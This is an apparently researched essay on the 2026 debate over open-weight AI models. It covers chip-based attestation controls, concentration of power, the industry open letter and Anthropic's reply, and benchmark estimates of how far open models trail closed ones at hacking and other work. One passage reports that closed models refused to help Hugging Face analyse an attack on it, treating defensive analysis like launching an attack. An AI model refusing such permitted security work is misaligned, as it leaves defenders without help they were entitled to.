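Restrictions on open models would mostly burden people nobody is worried about. The Atlantic Council lists American start-ups, scientists and researchers among the regular users of these models, and wants governments to "regulate conduct, not code". Uren says American companies have good reasons to choose Chinese models, which are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and have proved useful for security work. Hugging Face's investigation depended on both running a model on its own hardware and the model's usefulness for security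 work.

A ban on use is not worth its drawbacks if the aim is to stop attacks. Hacking a hospital is already illegal, and a further penalty for using K3 to do it would add little, except perhaps a charge that is easier to prove. A ban makes more sense against other dangers, such as a company relying on a foreign model that somebody has secretly trained to write insecure code.

### Checks built into the chips

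Gomes proposes letting weights circulate and building the controls into the hardware that runs them. He fears that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative will push users towards providers nobody monitors, and that countries with few chips will become more dependent on foreign clouds.

One design he discusses, called FlexHEG, puts a small security processor next to the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor can record what the chip does and sign the record with a secret key, so that an outsider can check, for instance, that a training run stayed below some limit without seeing the data. This is known as attestation. Gomes suggests three rules to begin with:

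- Any training run above a set amount of computation must produce a signed record.
- A model at about today's frontier or above must be tied to particular approved installations, so that nobody can secretly multiply it.
- Chips must check in at regular intervals, and lose some of their abilities if they don't.

Chips without an internet connection could hold a licence that expires unless somebody renews it. This matters because armies and other government users often keep their systems offline on purpose. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that the US government can run OpenAI's open-weight models on isolated classified networks without negotiating a usage policy.

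The second rule fits badly with the rest of the proposal. If a frontier model may run only on approved installations, its developer can't publish it in the ordinary sense, because most people who download it would have no approved installation to run it on. Enforcing the rule would also require every capable chip to recognise the model, even after fine-tuning has changed its weights. A simpler limit on how much unapproved work a chip can do avoids this problem, and Gomes includes one elsewhere among his safeguards. Such a limit would hinder someone trying to run 10,000 agents much more than someone who needs only one.

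The technology isn't ready for large models either. Most existing secure processors protect ordinary computer processors, which ran models about twelve times more slowly than AI chips in one test Gomes cites. He thinks persuading the industry to adopt the checks would be harder than building them. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips and TSMC makes them, so an agreement with those two companies would cover most of the leading chips. But K3.1 Pro also runs on Huawei's systems, according to TechNode, and the US government cannot put a security processor in those.

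Gomes argues that controlling new chips is enough because the uncontrolled share, made up of chips already in use, will shrink, and points out that the Montreal Protocol also allowed a transition of several years. If ten million uncontrolled chips were running when the rule started and a fifth of them wore out each year, about 1.07 million would remain after ten years. Cutting the stock of CFCs in existing equipment to 11 per cent would also cut the yearly leak to 11 per cent. But 1.07 million chips could still fill more than 130,000 eight-chip servers, and a person who wants to run one copy of a model needs only one server.

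### Whether this layer is concentrated enough

Large AI hardware is at least as concentrated by country as CFC production was. Gomes cites 2025 estimates that the United States had about three quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. Public clouds are more spread out. The two countries had 49 of the cloud regions (groups of data centres that one provider runs in one area) offering AI chips, and the rest of the world had 52.

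An operation with a million agents would need 160,000 chips, and few organisations could supply that many. Their data centres have fixed addresses and enormous power bills, which they must keep paying to run the agents. In these respects a giant data centre is much like a CFC plant, whoever trained the model it runs. But some of the largest operators will be governments or companies working for them, and a state that wants AI for surveillance is unlikely to close its own data centre.

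The comparison fails at the level of a single server. Chinese officials could visit all 37 of the country's CFC and halon factories, but eight-chip servers are far more numerous, and universities, banks and small cloud companies own them for good reasons. Unlike a foam maker, who had to keep buying CFCs, someone with a server and a copy of K3 needs nothing from anyone else except electricity.

The amount of hardware needed for a given ability is also falling. Gomes cites an estimate that the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the system behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in under two years. Cheaper chips account for part of that drop, but developers can also train smaller models to do what larger ones did. If the number of chips needed for K3's present abilities halved every year, a single chip would be enough in three years. A good laptop might be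 enough some years after that, and identity checks by cloud providers would then no longer restrict who could use those abilities.

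## The view that open weights are a cure for concentration

A government that can reach most AI users through a dozen companies can protect those users, but it can also cut them off, and so can the companies. Because of that danger, supporters of open weights see the small number of developers as the industry's main problem, while others see it as useful to governments. The supporters want capable models on as many computers as possible.

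### The letter of 24 July

Eight days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, while officials in Washington were discussing restrictions on Chinese models, 25 companies and other organisations put this case in an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face, the French developer Mistral, the security company CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They compare open weights to open-source software, which now runs much of the internet, and make several separate claims:

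- Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on a good model without training one or paying top prices for every task.
- Competition among developers, clouds and chipmakers lowers prices and spreads the gains.
- Customers who hold the weights control their own data and avoid being locked in to one supplier.
- Defenders against hackers need models as capable as the attackers'.
- A few closed models create "single points of failure", which can be breached or go wrong in ways outsiders cannot detect.

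The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still oppose prohibition. They ask the government to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared training data and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as an ordinary technique, but accept targeted legal action against unlawful copying from closed models. The letter does not mention China.

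Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Later signatories also include Amazon, AMD, Intel and SpaceX, but Anthropic did not sign. By 3 August there were more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei answered on 27 July in a post for Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, for some uses, strengthen competition. He wants three other measures:

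- **Chips.** The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling. Amodei thinks China can't build more powerful models than America's without American chips.
- **Distillation.** Governments should deter copying on an industrial scale, which he says can bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones.
- **Testing.** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to go through tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. (Alignment means whether a model reliably does what its developers intend.) He welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

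Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* replies that these demands come close to a ban. That seems unfair to the first two demands, which would slow Chinese developers whether or not they published anything. The objection to testing is stronger, because whether testing works as a ban depends largely on the pass mark. A closed model might pass because its developer filters dangerous requests, while an equally capable open model might fail because anyone can remove the filter. Amodei says testing should settle whether open models pose more risk, but someone has to decide beforehand what counts as failing.

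### Being cut off

In *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (Stanford HAI, 2026), Stanford computer scientist James Landay describes the risks of depending on a few AI companies. When a few companies control the best models, they decide who gets access, at what price, and whose values the models reflect. Customers also find it harder to leave over time, because the company accumulates their data and history. Landay cites the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as an example of customers suddenly losing access.

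Others compare concentration to feudalism. Ben Brooks warned of "digital feudalism" in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The blogger Scott Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, wrote in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten) that they could make the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs".

Some users need independence for practical reasons. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, which can't wait even a few tens of milliseconds for a distant server to reply and must keep working when its connection fails. However, a drone will run a much smaller model than K3.

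Downloaded weights can't be recalled, which protects whoever holds them but also alarms people who worry about misuse. People who use K3 through a hosting company can still lose access, so only someone with suitable hardware is safe from being cut off.

A downloaded model also becomes outdated. Many governments built national models on Llama, and they still have their copies, but Meta kept the more capable Muse Spark closed. Open weights protect people from suddenly losing a model, but they do much less for people who will need a better one in two years, because those people still depend on somebody publishing it.

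### Scrutiny and research

A researcher who has a model's weights can repeat an experiment exactly, examine the calculations inside the model, and retrain it to see what changes. She can do little of this with a closed model, which the developer may replace halfway through her study. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

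Landay calls releasing weights "open distribution". He would also like developers to release their code, their tools, and either the training data or a full account of it that outsiders can audit. A researcher can't find out how training data shaped a model's cultural assumptions without seeing the data. Moonshot's releases fall well short of this, while K2-Horizon, whose developers published its training data and code, comes much closer.

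Open research has helped open models. Nathan Lambert gives an example in his newsletter Interconnects. In late 2024, researchers introduced Gated Delta Networks, which let a model keep track of long texts with less computation. Moonshot developed a version of the idea and used it in K3, and Alibaba's recent Qwen models have a related design. This is good evidence for publishing methods, but a developer can do that without releasing the weights. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties group, points out that knowledge also spreads because AI researchers often change jobs, which California's limits on non-compete clauses make easier.

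The letter's signatories go further and say that outside scrutiny may be one of the most important routes to safety. Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. A researcher who publishes a flaw in K3 can help Moonshot improve its next model, but also informs anyone who wants to exploit the flaw in existing copies. Open-source software has the same problem, but its users usually want the fix, whereas people using K3 for crime would prefer to keep a flaw that makes it more likely to comply with their requests.

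### Attack and defence

The best evidence that defenders need open models is Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in. Brookings quotes the company's complaint that Claude Opus and Fable treated analysing an attack the same as launching one, so the company turned to an open model.

The break-in also counts against the view that closed models are safe because their developers control them, since the intruders were OpenAI's own models. But open weights may not have been the only solution to Hugging Face's problem. In Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson also recommends loosening the cybersecurity restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol. A closed developer could loosen them for security teams whose identity it had checked, although a company under attack may not have time to wait for the check.

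Stout has a point about scale. Billions of devices need protection from fraudulent messages and malicious software, and few owners will pay $200 a month for a leading model. Small open models could do much of this routine work cheaply.

Amodei's main counterexample is biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. A defender who finds a software flaw can write a repair and send it to millions of computers in a day. A model might design a vaccine just as quickly, but people still have to test, manufacture and administer it. The first Covid-19 vaccines won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and vaccinating half the world took roughly another year. Giving both sides the same model therefore helps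 the attacker more.

Alexander is less worried, partly because most bioterrorists have been very bad at carrying out attacks. In Wikipedia's list of attacks by people outside governments, the median number of deaths is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would frighten governments into acting before a catastrophic one became possible. He admits that attempts may be too rare to provide this warning.

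The size of that problem depends on how often people attempt attacks. Suppose AI takes 18 months to go from doubling an attack's effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold. If attempts occur at random, averaging one every two years, the chance of no attempt in that time is e^(−0.75), or about 47 per cent. With two attempts a year, it falls to about 5 per cent. Alexander thinks AI will make attempts more frequent, which would support his argument. Even then, a ban after the first attack would leave every already published model in circulation, so the warning would have to come before anyone released a model that could enable a catastrophic attack.

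### Freedom from the state

Alex Gladstein, who trains activists with the Human Rights Foundation, is more concerned with dissidents than with companies. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy, he describes an activist planning a protest overnight with an AI assistant. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her requests go to a company that a government can ask for information or a spy can infiltrate. She may also be unable to pay, because closed services generally require a bank card, which many people under authoritarian governments don't have. If she runs an open-weight model on her own laptop, she doesn't need to send her requests to a company or have a bank card.

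Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone can't yet run the personal agents activists need. Laptops do better, but K3 needs a server that few dissidents could buy or hide, and renting one means trusting a company again. A government that filters the internet can also block the download site, so Gladstein is too optimistic when he says nobody can stop people from downloading a model. The government would have more trouble stopping friends from passing the file on a memory stick.

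Gladstein's argument is strong for modest models. Activists don't need a model with world-class hacking skills to write a leaflet, organise volunteers or build a simple website. A government could allow models that do these things and still restrict models that can break into banks, so his argument gives little support to publishing the most capable ones. The police can also download the same models, and they have more servers to run them on.

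### Who makes money from what

Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell, described the debate as "extremely opportunistic" in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026). Axios and Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, both point out that the positions mostly match the financial interests of those who hold them.

| Organisation | What it sells | Likely effect of better open models | Position in July 2026 |
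|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | More customers who need chips | Led the letter |
| Replit | Coding tools built on other companies' models | Lower costs | Signed on the first day |
| Foundation Capital | Stakes in start-ups | Lower costs for its start-ups | Supported the letter |
| OpenAI | Mostly closed models | Pressure on prices | Signed within days |
| Anthropic | Closed models | Pressure on prices | Did not sign |

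Foundation Capital is unusually open about its financial interest. A start-up with an 80 per cent margin has 80 cents of each dollar of revenue left for engineering and sales, but the firm says the cost of running models has pushed many AI start-ups' margins down to 45 per cent.

OpenAI's signature may not mean much. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies would lock in their position and organised against them. The administration then backed off for the time being. OpenAI told the Times that open and closed models both have a role, and Anthropic declined to comment. Amodei's denial concerned a ban on open weights, so it doesn't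 rule out lobbying for narrower restrictions.

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Chip controls and action against distillation would both hold back competitors that undercut its prices. Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic too, but a rich company can afford the tests more easily than a small one. Amodei has held these views for years and they may well be right, but they also suit Anthropic's commercial interests.

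### Whether free models discourage new ones

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, raised a different objection in a 17 July post that the X user onusoz (2026) reproduced in full. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because, he argued, they slow AI down by discouraging investment in the next generation. He thought they might lead to "full AI communism", in which the state pays for AI and supplies it as a public service.

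The investment argument comes down to simple arithmetic:

profit = monthly earnings above running costs × months ahead − development cost

Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and earns $300 million a month above its running costs until somebody publishes an equally good one. With a nine-month lead, the developer makes a $700 million profit. With a four-month lead, it loses $800 million, and investors will be reluctant to pay for the next model.

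Thompson replies that earnings needn't fall to zero when the free model arrives, because open weights are not free to run. GPT-5.6 Sol costs $30 per million tokens of output and K3 costs $15, but K3 reportedly needs many more tokens for the same task. If it needs twice as many, the output costs the same. Thompson thinks Anthropic and OpenAI probably have some of the lowest costs for work of a given quality, so they can make money even when everyone charges the same price. In the example, if the developer still earned $100 million a month after its lead ended, it would recover the missing $800 million in eight months.

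Stout also objects to the charge of communism. He notes that companies have built profitable businesses on free software before, including Android and much of cloud computing, which run on Linux. He argues that free models are little threat to investment if customers keep paying for the best ones. If customers switch, he considers that competition, because they have decided the best models aren't worth the price.

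That is a good answer to Ball's complaint about markets, but it doesn't show that anyone will pay for the next frontier model. Linux was also much cheaper to develop than a leading AI model, and its contributors could improve it a piece at a time. Some supporters of open models want public money. Foundation Capital suggests $10 billion a year for five years, shared among ten university-led projects. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, calls for a research commons with public and philanthropic funding. "Communism" is the wrong word for these proposals, since neither would stop private companies from selling models. But Ball is right that free models may need funding from someone other than customers.

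Lambert accepts that open models will slow investment by cutting the leading developers' profits and making it harder for them to raise money. He thinks this is good for society, because it gives people more time to deal with new capabilities and leaves less power with a few companies. In Chizhik (2026), *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*, Neil Chilson, formerly of the US Federal Trade Commission, says that putting existing AI to use is also a kind of acceleration.

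There is little data on how large the effect is. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* describes earlier theoretical work in which openness helps rivals and can reduce investment, but finds that few researchers have tested this trade-off on real markets. Stanford HAI reported in November that AI investment had passed $1 trillion. K3 evidently did not deter all investors, but nobody knows how much they would have spent without it.

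### What kind of power open weights spread

People's views on open weights depend heavily on whom they expect to misuse power. Amodei worries about a terrorist with a capable model and about authoritarian governments. Gladstein works with people whose own governments are the threat. Brookings worries that a few closed developers would capture their regulators and write rules that keep competitors out.

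Both sides can cite the American government's conduct in 2026. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February after a dispute over the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Commerce Department took Anthropic's newest models offline in June. These actions would not reassure people who already distrusted governments. Ball, who is not an enthusiast for open weights, told Interconnects that the government's clash with Anthropic was probably "profoundly good" for open weights in the long run.

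Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon only because it controlled Claude. Nobody can refuse the government access to a model whose weights are public, and the government can already run OpenAI's open-weight models on its classified networks without agreeing on terms of use with the company. Publishing weights reduces companies' power, including their power to restrain the state.

Open weights also leave large differences between users, because the number of agents a user can run depends on how much hardware it can pay for. A small firm and a large cloud company that download K3 on the same day have equally capable agents, but the firm may be able to run fifty and the cloud company a million. Anyone who downloads the weights does gain independence from the developer, which can no longer raise their price, refuse their requests or switch off their copy.

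Even the open side of the industry is becoming more concentrated. On 3 September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that it would stay open to every developer and that users would not need Nvidia's chips. The companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027, according to *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (Inside the Suits, 2026), so nobody can yet judge whether he will keep those promises. Gladstein reports that when Huang briefly resigned in November, people in the industry feared that Nvidia's support for open weights would fade. Landay has a similar worry about Chinese developers. He says the result is the "same concentration of power, different flag" if "open" only means that people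 can download a model.

Lambert's position is closer to Amodei's than the July argument suggests. He thinks publishing Claude Mythos would have done relatively little harm, but he expects much more dangerous models and wants the best ones to stay closed for several months before similar open ones appear. Amodei wants test results to determine what developers can release, whereas Lambert mostly relies on open-weight publishers staying behind the best closed models. The July letter includes no requirements for a publisher that catches up.

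## How far open models trail closed ones, and what can be done in that time

Closed models may already have the lead of several months that Lambert wants, but published estimates of that lead range from about two to ten months. The difference matters a lot to someone trying to fix software before attackers get a new tool.

### Measuring the lag

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines its results into a single score called the Progress Index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the number of days between a publicly available closed model first scoring at least as well and the open model's weights coming out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's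 Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind on release.

The 64 and the 93 are both right, but they measure different things. If a new open model came out every six months and always matched the closed models of two months earlier, the best open model would be eight months behind just before each release. The abilities each new model made public would be between two and eight months old, or about five on average if closed models improved steadily. The lag at release, two months in this example, is the shortest delay for anything new in the model.

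The research group Epoch AI has its own index, with a version for hacking skills. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model on that version. It scored 160, while the closed GPT-5.4 had reached 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had reached 162 in April, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The lag of six to seven months is measured from those months to mid-October. GLM-5.3 had been out for about a month by then, so its lag at release was probably five or six months. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

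In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used its own hacking tests to estimate that leading open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On long attacks against simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The short tasks are also limited, since only eight of the 70 are at expert level.

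AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together that month but didn't estimate its lag in months. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited them to a few tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark of 41 browser flaws. CAISI reports that K3 scored 32 per cent on it and GLM-5.2 scored 24. On the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. K3 was clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but one benchmark is weak evidence of how many months it had gained.

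### Why the figures disagree

How far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails closed models depends on what is tested. In spring 2026, CAISI put its general abilities about eight months behind the best closed models. AISI found it five months behind on short hacking tasks. On the simulated company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

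The evidence conflicts on whether open models are further behind at hacking than at other work. Epoch AI found an average general lag of four months for early 2026, which is shorter than its later figure for hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. The model's general abilities matched those of a closed model from six months before, while its hacking matched that of one from four months before. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

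The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that uses 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent to GPT-5.5's 81 on a public test of fixing software, but 42 to GPT-5.5's 78 on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language. Every model CAISI tested scored at least 95 per cent on school-competition mathematics, so those tests can no longer show much of a gap.

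Two indexes from the same company can rank the same models differently. On Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, K3.1 Pro only drew level with Fable 5.1. On the company's other main index, it scored 55 in October, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Turning scores into months requires some statistics. CAISI uses a scale on which 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten:

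odds of the better model = odds of the weaker model × 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

If a model has an even chance at a task, one that is 400 points better has odds of ten to one, or a 91 per cent chance. CAISI can then look up when American models had the same score as the Chinese model it is testing. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 prefers to fit a trend line to each group of models and measure the distance between the lines. This stops one unusual release from swinging the result, but it can hide a real change of pace, and the result depends on the kind of line fitted.

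The group METR measures the length of task, in hours of human work, that AI models can complete half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's data and finds that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. The task length closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)). For open models, it doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

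Forecasts like that have a poor record. Dborin's *Prediction* used the closing gap on an Artificial Analysis index to forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured the gap that day and found the best open model three months behind.

Most of these comparisons also give each model the same number of tokens or attempts, but an attacker has a budget in dollars. At advertised prices, one run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. One Opus run therefore cost as much as 71 DeepSeek runs. If a cheaper model had a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt, 71 independent attempts would give it a 51 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model that fails at a particular step will usually fail there again. Still, the lag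 for an attacker with a fixed budget may be shorter than the published figures.

### How the lag has moved since 2024

Raschka puts Llama 3.1 71 days behind closed models, which matches the gap between GPT-4o's release on 13 May 2024 and Llama 3.1's that July. Cloutier and colleagues, who use different benchmarks for each period, find that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December, more than seven months after GPT-4o's release. The choice of benchmarks alone can therefore change the estimated lag from about two months to more than seven.

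On Raschka's measure, the lag was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 days for Kimi K3 and 64 days for K3.1 Pro. According to the LessWrong post, however, the gap was smallest around the release of R1. Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months in October 2025, which rose to four in early 2026. Cloutier and colleagues found that the catch-up time halves with each period, but Epoch AI's averages don't show this.

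The trend in hacking is a little clearer. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, compared with four to seven months in July 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, says the gap has "broadly held" since July. It compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, just under five months after Mythos 5 came out on 9 June.

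| Measured by | Skill | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average of the best | 3 months |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
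| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | Trend | 4.4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 months |

Open models can become more dangerous even if they stay equally far behind closed ones, because they keep improving. In June the US government thought Mythos 5 dangerous enough to order it taken offline for foreigners. By November anyone could download a model that did about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks.

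### Models that outsiders can't test

Raschka's comparison starts when the public can first use a closed model, which may be months after its developer first had it. He notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Take the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis, GLM-5.3 has similarly strong abilities. (Epoch's index puts it five points lower.) CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. Counted to that date, the lag could be any of these:

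- seven months, from mid-February, when Cloutier and colleagues suggest that Mythos finished training
- just over five months, from the announcement
- just over three months, from 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public

The time before a public release helps only if somebody uses it for defence. Fasano and colleagues say Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview secret, the lag would have been just as long, but the companies that write the software would have had no reason to hurry.

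### From a lag to a head start

A simple formula shows what a lag is worth:

months exposed = months needed for defence − lag, or zero if the lag is longer

If a defence takes twelve months to put in place, a lag of 6.5 months leaves people exposed for 5.5 months, and a lag of three leaves them exposed for nine.

| Time needed for defence | Exposed with a 3-month lag | Exposed with a 5-month lag | Exposed with a 6.5-month lag |
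|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 months | 9 | 7 | 5.5 |
| 36 months | 33 | 31 | 29.5 |

A few extra months help most when the defence takes six months to a year. They make no difference to a defence that takes two months, and little to one that takes three years.

The formula assumes that defenders start work on the day a closed model first has the ability. If they start two months late, they lose two months of the lag. The formula also treats everyone as unprotected until the last day, which is too pessimistic. If defenders fix flaws at a steady rate over twelve months, 75 per cent remain after a three-month lag and 46 per cent after a 6.5-month lag. The shorter lag leaves 1.6 times as many exposed months, but 2.7 times as much total exposure when each month is weighted by the share of flaws still unfixed.

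A bigger limitation is that the formula covers only flaws that exist when the closed model appears. Programmers keep introducing new ones, and once an open model can find them, attackers can look for each new flaw as soon as it exists, so the lag gives defenders no head start on it.

### How fast people fix software

AI has made finding software flaws much faster than fixing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4 per cent therefore had a recorded fix seven months after Glasswing began. At that pace, fixing the rest would take 13 years. The true pace is surely faster, since some reports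 are recent and a maintainer may fix a flaw before anyone updates the list, but twelve months looks optimistic for fixing them all.

Attackers ignore most flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports more than 100,000 flaws by the middle of that month. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent. The same share of the 4,866 would be about 68. Maintainers can't know which 68, but they could start with flaws in popular software that anyone can reach over the internet. Because the total has doubled, a steady share still means twice as many exploited flaws, and the share could rise if AI makes attacks cheap enough to be worth trying on obscure software.

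Fixing a flaw can help attackers. Open-source developers usually publish a fix in the code before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study the change to work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) showed in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could do this with the Firefox browser. For six releases, it turned published fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each. K3 failed a different test, on Chrome, in July, but that failure no longer shows that serious browser attacks are beyond open models. A five-month head start doesn't solve this problem, because every new fix gives attackers another chance. Browser makers would have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

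People disagree about how much harm has followed. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be an "actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight from the start. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he had seen little public evidence of a change, and he expected existing trouble to accelerate rather than jump suddenly. A rush of critical flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". At the end of the month Lambert mostly stood by his view, though he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He also points out that a browser attack works only if the attacker can get people to visit the page.

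His evidence is stronger for September than for April. When GLM-5.3 arrived, Glasswing's members had been finding flaws for about five months, and everyone else had received a public warning. If little went wrong, the delay may be part of the reason. We can't know what would have happened if Mythos had been available to download in April. It is also unclear how many of October's problems involved open models.

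### What one more release adds

Some of the harm that people do with a new open model would have happened anyway, with an older model or a search engine. The marginal risk of a release is the part that would not:

marginal risk = expected harm if the model is published − expected harm if it is not

The most direct way to estimate how much a model helps is to give it to one group of people and only existing tools to another, then compare their results. Hong and colleagues ran such a trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to work with AI models or with the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI completed a core set of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it.

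That difference isn't significant, but this doesn't prove that AI was useless, because so few people finished in either group that only a very large effect would have stood out. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have been anything from a slight hindrance to a large help. The participants used models from mid-2025, which were more than a year older than K3.1 Pro. The result is reassuring about novices using those models, but it is much weaker evidence about trained biologists or the models people can now download.

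If Amodei is right that defence against a new virus takes years, the bottom row of the exposure table applies, and a lag a few months longer or shorter hardly matters. Whether a release adds any serious biological risk matters more, and somebody needs to find that out beforehand. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 showed that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but CAISI didn't check whether the answers were right, so the tests can't settle whether the release added serious risk.

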